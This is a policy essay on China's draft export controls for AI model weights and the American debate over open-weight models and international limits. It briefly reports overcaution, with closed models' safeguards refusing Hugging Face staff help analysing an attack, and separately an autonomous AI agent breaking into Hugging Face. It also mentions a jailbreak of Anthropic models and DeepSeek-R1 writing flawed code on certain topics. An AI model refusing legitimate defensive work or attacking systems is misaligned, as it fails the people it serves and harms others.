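The ministry offers "automatic licences and other facilitation measures" to companies that open-source a restricted AI technology. It says this will basically mean that a company can export as soon as it reports. The same treatment covers computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, the manufacture of chips abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. Akin notes that the ministry has not released all the details of these measures and that they apply only to the restricted entries. Nobody could therefore get an automatic licence to publish a model trained on core data.

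The draft also exempts technology that is already public, through open release or academic papers. As Akin reads the draft, this exemption covers every AI entry, including the prohibited ones. The first publication of a model's weights is an export that needs a licence, even if only an automatic one. After that, nobody needs Chinese permission to copy, host or modify them. ChinaTalk sees an incentive for companies to rush to release any model above the thresholds before the final rule arrives, since whatever is public by then would be exempt.

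The ministry promised "more facilitation and support" for exports needed for capacity-building, technology sharing and joint rule-making among members of WAICO, the intergovernmental body that China launched in July. It did not say what form this would take. Since open releases would already pass almost at once, the extra support presumably covers things that companies do not publish, such as private weights, training methods or help with installing a model. If so, WAICO would offer its members a favoured route to what Chinese companies keep private, which it did not do at its launch.

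### One large model, four ways of reaching foreign users

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), published by 人民网, the People's Daily website. That is enough to meet the draft's size test, regardless of the model's computation or rank. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reported in July 2026 that Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 27 July. If it did, K3 is already public and outside the draft. A hypothetical successor of the same size can still show how the rules would work, assuming that Moonshot trains it on no core or important data and that the catalogue has taken effect in its October form.

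To release a model openly, Moonshot would report its plan to publish the weights, receive an automatic licence and post them. Until the catalogue takes effect, it would register instead. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and had completed both open release and licensing for use abroad. MiniMax said the next day that its registration covered some recent models and some forthcoming ones, according to *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this an approval, though the post it quotes describes a registration process.

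The interim system did not stop Chinese companies from publishing, and it worked within a week. It is less clear what the two cases show about the largest models. Exame notes that the report named no model versions, destination countries or individual permits. ChinaTalk finds no DeepSeek model above two trillion parameters and no released Chinese model above 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek must therefore have registered because it thought one of its models ranked in the top ten, because a model fell under another entry, such as the one on agents, or out of caution. It is not yet known what happens when a company asks to publish something that officials would rather withhold.

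The ministry has also not defined open source for the automatic licence. A strict definition that required developers to release training data and code as well as weights would exclude most Chinese developers, which would defeat the ministry's stated aim. The ministry has not said whether officials may refuse an automatic licence or examine the model before granting one.

If Moonshot delivered unpublished weights to a foreign cloud company, or to a foreign bank that wanted to run the model in its own building, it would need an ordinary licence, which officials decide case by case. The ministry treats local deployment abroad as an export. Moonshot would need the licence even if it kept the intellectual property, because the customer would still gain the ability to run the model. But if Moonshot published the weights first, anyone could download them, including the cloud company, and there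 would be no controlled technology left to license.

As a result, it is easier to give the weights to everyone than to one known customer. A release ban, by contrast, would forbid publication but could allow delivery to a customer whom the developer has checked and can hold to a contract.

Moonshot might instead run the model in a data centre that it owns abroad, for example in Singapore. Although no other company would receive the weights, the ministry still counts this as an export because restricted technology leaves China. It offers an automatic licence because it considers the risk relatively controllable. It has not said whether servers that a Chinese company rents from a foreign provider count as the company's own, which is important for companies that cannot afford to build data centres abroad. It also has not addressed models that a Chinese company trains entirely in a foreign data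 centre, whose weights might never cross the border.

If Moonshot keeps the weights on servers in China and sells API access, the control does not apply, because no restricted technology leaves the country. The same goes for apps, websites and software sold as an online service. If the servers are abroad, selling access is still uncontrolled, but moving the weights there is an export. The ministry also exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a customer's own device, but it does not define the term, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies against relying on the label. The ministry exempts API access to models in the restricted class but does not mention prohibited models trained on core data, so a company cannot safely assume that it may sell access to them.

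### Safety, trade secrets or leverage

The draft could be a first step towards limiting dangerous models, a way to protect Chinese know-how, or a way to influence countries that use Chinese technology. Each purpose would give China a different interest in a treaty.

The ministry's stated aims support reading the controls as a safety measure. It says they are meant to keep AI under human control, prevent misuse and advance international governance, and it offers to work with other countries, on equal terms, to prevent the spread of AI technology and the loss of control over it. The timing also fits this reading. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, notes that the draft appeared while China and the United States were making progress on AI safety talks and on a channel for notifying each other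 of AI incidents. The prohibition on malicious-code technology is plainly a safety measure, as is the ban, among the biomedical entries, on exporting techniques that make pathogens more dangerous.

But the safety reading does not easily explain the draft's treatment of large models. If the worry is that non-state actors will obtain a dangerous capability, an automatic licence to publish the weights makes it available to all of them. A defender of the safety reading can reply that the prohibitions are meant to catch the dangerous cases, and that officials at least learn of a release beforehand through registration. This reply has some force, but it would be stronger if the draft required general models to be tested for dangerous abilities before publication.

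If the safety reading is right, a treaty would extend controls that China has already begun to develop. The government would have an export law that covers weights, a legal category for technologies too dangerous to export, and a system that gives it advance notice. To ban releases, it would need to refuse licences for models above the agreed threshold instead of granting them automatically. The prohibited entries on malicious code and pathogens would be a natural place to start, because they cover much the same dangers as the joint standards on biological and other weapons risks that Scher and colleagues recommend. China would still have to accept a danger test that other states had helped to write and give them some way to check the results.

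On the intellectual-property reading, the draft's main purpose is to keep valuable know-how in China. ChinaTalk interprets the entries on frontier models, chip design, memory chips and computing clusters this way. It also quotes Xi telling a study session in 2020 that "Intellectual property protection weighs on national security", which suggests that Chinese officials may not treat protecting intellectual property and protecting national security as separate purposes. Much in the draft supports the intellectual-property reading. Methods for training a model cheaply are far more useful to a competitor than to a terrorist, and a top-ten ranking for efficiency or popularity suggests that a model is valuable. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, and many of the solar entries concern factory processes, for which a safety explanation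 is rather strained.

Open release gives away only part of the know-how because, as ChinaTalk notes, the training data, the way the company prepared it and the training code stay private. The draft would let a company publish finished weights while protecting the data and methods used to make them. This reading explains the odd order of difficulty among the four routes better than the safety reading does, although it does not explain why selling finished weights privately should be harder than publishing them.

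If China's aim is to protect know-how, it does not need a treaty, and verification would make one hard to accept. To confirm how a company trained a model, foreign inspectors would need to see checkpoints, source code and training methods. These items are on the draft list, so showing them to a foreigner might require an export licence. This would be a problem for a cap on training, but a release ban that inspectors could verify from public websites would mostly avoid it.

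On one reading, the draft controls are meant to give Beijing leverage over other countries. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies in which Chinese dominance gives Beijing that kind of power, and recent additions concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials. Large models may now belong there. Mondaq reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many different models. That is a large share, though it covers only one platform, whose customers are probably keener on cheap models than most. Foreign businesses have noticed the risk, and *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty it could create for Indian companies. The promise of easier terms for WAICO members also looks like a reward for siding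 with Beijing.

Leverage over rare earths works because buyers need new shipments every month. Beijing could withhold the next version of a model, which would hurt users who want to stay near the frontier, but the versions they had already downloaded would keep running. Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked account, made a similar argument on political grounds, saying that Washington uses export bans to protect its dominance and that China "is not following this path". Even if that claim is doubted, a licence granted on filing would give Beijing little leverage. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, offers a milder explanation, that China is responding to Western demands for sovereignty over key technologies and wants to regulate access to its own.

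If the draft controls are meant to give China leverage, Beijing might find a release ban more attractive than its public defence of openness suggests. If nobody could publish strong weights, every foreign user would need a provider, and the ministry would decide through its licences who could run a Chinese model on their own machines. It could let governments in WAICO receive weights that others could not. China would then seek a ban that left it free to supply partners, and the states that depend on those supplies would want the treaty to guarantee their access. But the United States would probably gain more from such an arrangement, since its companies have more chips.

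The intellectual-property reading best fits the draft's provisions on large models, and the safety reading best fits those on malicious code and pathogens. The evidence for leverage as a motive is thinner, but the rule would give officials that power whatever their reasons for writing it. Once the catalogue takes effect, all the largest Chinese models will be subject to export licensing, though open releases will still be allowed. To block them, officials might only need to change the conditions for an automatic licence. China could therefore comply quickly with a treaty limiting releases, but it could allow them again just as quickly, so other signatories would want a commitment that the commerce ministry could not revise on its own.

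## The American case for open models

The Trump administration has supported open weights since 2025, largely because it wants developers everywhere to build on American models instead of Qwen or DeepSeek. Chinese officials present China's open models as something the country shares with the world, but American officials see American companies losing a market to them.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

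The administration set out its position in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a national strategy that the White House published on 23 July. A short section encourages open-source and open-weight AI, mostly for domestic reasons that resemble the benefits AISI lists: independence from a closed provider, privacy for sensitive data, and access to weights for research. Only a few sentences cover the strategic reason. The White House wanted "leading open models founded on American values", as FedScoop, a federal technology news site, reported, and it thought open models had "geostrategic" value because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

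This resembles Zhang Huibin's argument that countries which adopt China's models will come to accept Chinese standards, and it has the same weakness, since a foreign developer can retrain an American model as freely as a Chinese one. The commercial part is sounder, because people who build on a family of models also write software for it and tend to buy the chips and cloud services on which it runs best.

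The White House left each developer to decide whether to publish its model weights. It promised a supportive environment, mainly through easier access to computing for startups and academics. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support unexpected because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared.

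On the same day, Trump signed an executive order on exporting American AI. It told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, with government help in financing the sales. The models in a package need not be open. The United States can therefore spread its AI abroad through open models or through these packages, and a release ban would interfere only with the first. Open models matter most to this strategy where customers cannot afford the package or do not want to depend on an American supplier.

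Little funding or institutional support followed the endorsement of open models. Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House's August 2026 list of 15 technologies critical to national security included crypto but left out open-weight AI. The omission may mean little, since such lists usually name broad fields. But in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, Reuters cited only "a few steps" of support by November, including public statements by Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office.

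### Kimi K3 and the talk of restrictions

During 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report. In April 2026 Kratsios accused China of stealing American companies' intellectual property on an "industrial scale" through distillation.

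Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the question urgent in July. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Officials considered procurement rules and cybersecurity warnings that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. Reports that some officials were considering a ban alarmed the industry.

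### The industry letter

More than 200 companies and organisations replied on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published. Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz signed it, as did several European companies, including France's Mistral. OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed, also signed, but Anthropic declined.

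Many signatories stand to gain from open models. Nvidia sells chips, and open models spread the demand for chips beyond a handful of large developers. Cloud companies rent out the machines that run these models. DoorDash, a delivery company, already sends some of its internal work to Kimi. OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish anything.

The signatories start from open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argue that the United States will lead in AI by spreading it through factories, hospitals and small businesses, not by having one superior model. They say open weights lower costs, let customers change suppliers, and keep a few companies from collecting most of the gains. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to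 trace, but write that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights". In their view, defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. Open weights let many more people look for faults.

An incident that same month supports the point about defenders. When an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the company's requests for help analysing the attack. Its staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model run on their own servers. The attackers turned out to be agents from OpenAI, so keeping weights closed had not prevented the harm. But this is a single case, and it concerns software, where defenders can quickly fix the flaws they find.

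The comparison with open-source software is weaker than the signatories suggest. When someone finds a bug in a shared program, the maintainers fix it and most users install the fix. If a model can help an attacker, the developer can publish a safer version, but the attacker can keep the old one. The signatories also ask that protections respond to "real and demonstrated harms". If that means harms that testers have demonstrated before release, it is compatible with a threshold. If it means harms that have already occurred, the protection would arrive after the weights had spread. The signatories say governments should avoid "premature restrictions", which leaves room for a later limit, but they do not say what would make one timely.

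The signatories distinguish distillation, a common method for improving and checking models, from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". They want targeted legal and commercial remedies for those efforts and oppose sweeping restrictions on distillation itself. They do not say when distillation becomes unlawful, which is the point in dispute between Washington and Moonshot.

### Amodei's alternative

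Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered within days. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote on the company's website, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that a ban would shield companies like his from competition but said this had never been his goal.

His argument against a ban starts from two concerns. The main one is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, since the worst model might be one that a government trained in secret and gave only to its army. His second concern is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, together with models whose goals diverge from those of their makers. He thinks open weights may well be riskier here,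 for much the same reasons AISI gives, but he argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not help because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Amodei proposes three measures instead. He wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling. He also wants it to deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier even though they have fewer chips. Finally, he would require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, but would exempt the weaker models of startups and universities.

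He agrees with much of what the letter says about cost, competition and customers' control, but disputes its claim that wide access favours defenders. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years at best to produce. He would settle the matter by testing. Tests of a model can measure whether it gives such help, but not how well defenders would cope, which depends on vaccines and public health systems.

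Amodei does not say what should happen to a model that fails testing. If failure blocks publication, his third measure amounts to a ban on releasing models above a danger threshold, though the same standard would apply to closed models. If failure only produces a warning, the measure does not limit release. Testing would also burden open developers more, because a company that sells API access can respond to a poor result by adding filters and monitoring around the model, while an open developer has to change the model itself. Amodei points to research, some of it Anthropic's, that may make open weights safer, but his rivals can reasonably note that Anthropic earns its money by selling access to its models.

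His position is the closest of the American ones to an international limit. He writes that effective testing would have to be global and that the Chinese Communist Party "would need to be on board", and he thinks cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Critics of regulation object even to domestic testing. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser when the Action Plan appeared, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

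### The testing framework of August 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary programme in which companies give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August officials explained the resulting framework to leading AI companies in a closed meeting. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the framework would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported an exemption for open models. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, added that officials had told the companies that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested.

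No official text or named official has confirmed that Chinese models are exempt. A White House official told reporters before the meeting that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press accounts, says that the White House did not intend to publish the framework. The reports of an exemption rely on unnamed people, but they are consistent with one another, and if the framework covers only closed American models, Chinese open models fall outside it.

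Leaving Chinese models out has a practical explanation. An American voluntary programme has no leverage over Moonshot, and government testers can download a Chinese model once it is public, as they did with DeepSeek's, though by then everyone else can too. American developers of open models, however, could hand over the weights before publishing them, so their exemption appears intended to spare them a burden. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that day that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. The exemption may not be permanent. According to Xinhua, open models could face review later if their capabilities jump.

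### Who wants what in Washington

By November Chinese models had become the main concern. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report of 18 November, describes a plan under discussion at the Treasury and Kratsios's office. It would require companies that use Chinese AI, such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen, to disclose this on their websites. Officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, though it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Reuters had reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

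Two Republican committee chairs in the House, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, asked the administration in November to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. Their committees' report on American dependence on these models, which Uren (2026) discusses in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, found that companies can pay up to 30 times as much per unit of text for access to American models. It also examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the last of which built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. All three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

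Uren finds the report "a bit handwavy" about specific security risks. The Manhattan Institute cites more concrete evidence, a 2025 test by the security company CrowdStrike in which mentioning topics such as Tibet made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws. The institute also says that nobody has published evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state. The CrowdStrike result is a good reason to keep such a model away from sensitive systems, but it has little to do with biological weapons or large-scale hacking, the dangers used to argue for a release ban.

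Garbarino and Moolenaar also want the government to give American open developers more computing power, so that companies have a domestic alternative to Chinese models. A treaty that limited releases in both countries would restrain China, as they wish, but it would also deprive companies of the strongest American open models.

Others fear that any restriction will spread. Luther Lowe of the startup investor Y Combinator warned that political trouble for Nvidia could lead to a crackdown on open weights that would hurt small companies. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Both arguments concern open weights in general, so they would apply equally to international and domestic limits.

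In the administration's latest statement, on 24 November, a White House official told Reuters that its "clear and long-standing policy has been strong support for" open-weight models. The day before, Nvidia had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after he resigned over a personal scandal. People familiar with the matter said that Trump and Vice-President Vance had intervened for him partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models. The White House did not comment on that motive. As of mid-November, officials had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

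### A bill and a bargain

The main bill on the subject promotes American open models without limiting anyone's releases. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), the House received it on 27 August 2026, under a title that calls for the Commerce Department to encourage the use of such models. Its sponsor, Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, calls it the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. According to his office's summary, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the department would identify what keeps businesses from adopting American open models and work with companies to remove those barriers. It would also assess the leading models from "foreign adversaries" for censorship, data security, safeguards against misuse, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and publish comparisons with American models on cost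 and performance. Only models from U.S. persons would count as "qualified open models".

A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, the last step on record. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the party's plans for AI as still unclear.

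The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, could affect open developers more. It would set duties according to what a system can do, requiring companies that train the most capable models to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviewers (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Representative Jay Obernolte, one of its backers, hoped for a hearing in November. Such duties would also apply to open models unless Congress exempted them.

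The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a bargain with the closed developers, who want Congress to protect them from antitrust limits on cooperation between competitors so that they can work together against theft and distillation. In return, the institute would have them publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. It thinks developers choose Qwen and DeepSeek partly because American releases are occasional and voluntary, so nobody can plan around them. By its figures, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5 percent.

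The proposal would increase American releases, but it would also limit them, because a model that failed the evaluation would stay private. The institute admits that the models must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developers' intellectual property, and that there may be little room to meet all three conditions. Chinese progress will leave even less room, because if the best Chinese open models become dangerous, an American model that outperforms them will probably be dangerous too, and the evaluators will have to fail it or lower their standard. An international limit that also held back the strongest Chinese releases would ease that pressure, which gives supporters of American open models a reason to want one.

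## The United States and binding international AI rules

Since February 2025, the Trump administration has rejected international authority over AI at a series of meetings, while using strong powers over AI models at home. An order it issued in June 2026 took Anthropic's two best models offline for 18 days. The United States can evidently restrict models, but it is less clear whether it would promise other governments to do so, or whether American law would let it keep that promise.

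### The refusals, from Paris to New Delhi

The first refusal came at the AI Action Summit in Paris, three weeks after Trump took office. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator's *Read*). He refused to sign the closing statement, which had no legal force (Deseret News, 2025). He also complained of foreign governments "tightening the screws on US tech companies" and said that "America cannot and will not accept that" (Bloomberg Government, *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*, 2025).

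In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI. Neither can make rules. The same day, the United States cast the only vote against a separate resolution on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

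The United States openly declared its opposition a month later, on 24 September, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the Security Council that it would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". Sources differ on the words that followed. The United Nations press summary *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* has him rejecting centralized control "in" global governance of AI, while the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* has "and" instead of "in". The first wording would leave room for a looser form of global governance, which the second rejects as well.

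In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Associated Press reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that with this panel the UN had gone far beyond its "mandate and competence". The panel has no power over any state, so she was objecting to the UN's involvement itself.

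Kratsios (2026) made the broadest statement the same month in New Delhi, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, adding that the administration had said so many times. Even so, the United States endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration. Brookings (2026) infers that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. This inference seems right, and such a policy would allow shared standards for testing open models but not a treaty with inspectors.

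### The reasons behind them

Kratsios's main argument in New Delhi concerned sovereignty. He said that AI governance serves particular people and so "must be local", and he dismissed international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Any effective treaty limits what its members may do, and the United States has accepted such limits before, in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, because it wanted other countries to accept them too. Kratsios did not explain why AI should be different.

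He also argued that regulation holds back innovation. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks fear kept from fulfilling its promise for decades, and said that a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries". The objection about incumbents applies especially to a ban on releasing weights, because the ban would spare companies that sell access to their models.

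Kratsios pressed hardest on the danger of centralized power. He told the Security Council that broad over-regulation encourages centralization and makes it more likely that AI will serve "tyranny and conquest". In New Delhi he said that rules made in the name of safety increase the danger of "tyrannical control". MIRI's draft treaty would create an international body that can inspect laboratories and stop training runs, and someone with these fears would see that body as a threat in itself. A ban on releasing weights would need much less administration, although somebody would still have to decide which models were too dangerous.

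CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* attributes the administration's opposition to global rules partly to scepticism that AI is dangerous enough to need them. Kratsios listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he thinks impede progress. Someone who holds this view has no reason to accept MIRI's argument for a halt. But in the same statement, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Kratsios accepted that improper use of AI can "erode deterrence" and destabilize relations between states. An argument for limits based on hacking or weapons would at least start from something the administration has conceded.

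The refusals still leave room for an agreement negotiated between two governments, with no permanent body above them. Kratsios told the Security Council that he trusted "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", and he recommended dealmaking and diplomacy. Such an agreement would be consistent with what he said, though one administered by the UN clearly would not. By the autumn of 2026 Washington was talking to Beijing about AI safety. Axios (2025) warns that the US position may leave the country outside any global agreement on how to handle an AI disaster.

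### Weights in American export rules

The Biden administration introduced US controls of its own in the AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule mainly limited sales of advanced chips, with limits that varied by country. It also required licences to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, but exempted models whose weights were already published.

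The exemption follows from how export licensing works. Officials decide whether to grant a licence based on who will receive the item and how the recipient will use it. A developer who posts weights publicly cannot know either, because anyone may download them. To license open weights, the government would have to forbid publication or make developers check the identity of every user. According to the law and policy site Just Security, this would destroy "the core of open access" and do little about misuse inside the United States. American export regulations also generally do not cover information that is already freely available to the public.

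The resulting rule controlled the weights that companies already guard but not those that anyone can copy. A company could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its weights. China's draft would likewise make publishing weights easier than selling them privately. The US exemption mattered little while Chinese training runs stayed far below the threshold, but it would matter more once open models passed it.

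Kratsios said in New Delhi that Trump had repealed the rule. The administration had dropped it in 2025, but the text remained in the regulations until 16 November 2026. The Commerce Department formally rescinded it that day, noting that it "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

The department replaced it with a rule about computing power. Companies now need a licence to export chips to any data centre in the world that would give firms from China or certain other countries remote use of more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100s. Officials said they might restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion. The rule reaches into other countries' data centres, which is in tension with the administration's defence of national sovereignty. It also shows that Washington prefers to control chips, which officials can count and stop in transit, rather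 than published model weights, which cross borders in minutes.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The only time Washington has applied export controls to AI models, the models were closed. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Officials cited a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop the models from helping with hacking. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the requirement the first American export control on an AI model itself. They note that the executive order setting up voluntary testing, which Trump had signed ten days earlier, disclaimed any licensing.

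Department officials first gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take one of the models offline, according to a Washington Post report cited in Eternally Radical Idea's *The online ‘safety’ trap*. The government did not publish the order. Anthropic's shutdown of both models, which applied to Americans as well as foreigners, lasted 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. The newsletter thezvi reports in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that Mythos came back first, for "more than 100 American institutions", while the public was still waiting for Fable.

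The order treated the use of a model as an export even though the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. China's draft, by contrast, leaves API access from Chinese servers uncontrolled. For more than two weeks, a person in Paris could download any open-weight model that an American company had published but could not use Fable.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the order did lasting damage to trust in American suppliers. They say that as much as 70 percent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, so a ban on foreign nationals keeps many engineers from accessing their own company's models. Some of those staff will have become citizens, so the ban affects a smaller share, though probably still a large one. Z.ai released an open model the day after the order, and a Japanese company promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser read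 both as replies to the order. Large models take a long time to train, so the order can explain how these companies timed and advertised their products, but not why they built them.

R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, adds that the restriction did not contain the danger. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April and gave access only to selected defenders, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, reported comparable results from older open-weight models working in parallel on the same software. This is a good reason not to expect too much from a limit on any single model. But the firms were searching code in which Mythos had already found flaws, which was probably easier than searching without that knowledge. Their results also show that models already in circulation can do some of this work, which supporters of a ban would see as a reason to have acted sooner.

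The June episode showed other governments considering a release ban that the American government can restrict a named model within hours and take weeks to restore it, without consulting anyone abroad. In New Delhi, Kratsios had promised buyers of American AI infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." A government that gave up strong open weights would lose its protection against another such order.

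### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it.

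None of those three measures restricts the publication of weights. They concern how a company supervises itself and would apply equally whether it publishes its models or sells access to them. An auditor might advise against releasing a model, but the company could publish it anyway. At least two of the signatories, Google and OpenAI, have published open-weight models, and the government's testing framework reportedly exempts such models from review.

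The accord is therefore closest to a voluntary promise by companies, sponsored by the president. It leaves out American developers who did not sign, and foreign governments cannot rely on it because the signatories made their promises to each other and to Trump. It could contribute to an international limit only indirectly. If outside auditors learn to judge whether a model is dangerous, a later agreement could use their methods.

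### Whether Washington could bind itself

Under the Constitution, a president who wanted to join a treaty banning open-weight releases would need the consent of two thirds of the senators present, which in practice means support from both parties. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, three years after President Clinton signed it, although the United States had stopped testing in 1992 and continued to refrain. The United States could likewise hold back open-weight releases for its own reasons while declining to promise that it always would.

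A president can make an executive agreement without the Senate's approval. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, then left, rejoined and left again as presidents changed. An executive agreement gives the president no new power over private companies, so a ban on releasing model weights would have to rest on a law that Congress had already passed, most obviously export law.

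How far that law reaches depends on timing. Khawam thinks export controls can still help with open weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". The government's last chance to act against the developer is just before publication. As a small precedent, Commerce Department rules have since 2020 covered certain computer files for making guns, even when someone simply posts them online. The department could try to write a similar rule for weights that fail a danger test, but it would have far less control over a Chinese model posted from China. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials hinted in July at export controls on Chinese open models, but US export law is poorly suited to restricting models that come from abroad. Only Beijing could stop those releases, so an American ban on its own would mostly hold back American companies.

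The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, is the harder obstacle. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. A treaty would not settle the question in the government's favour, because the Supreme Court has made clear that no international agreement can override the Constitution.

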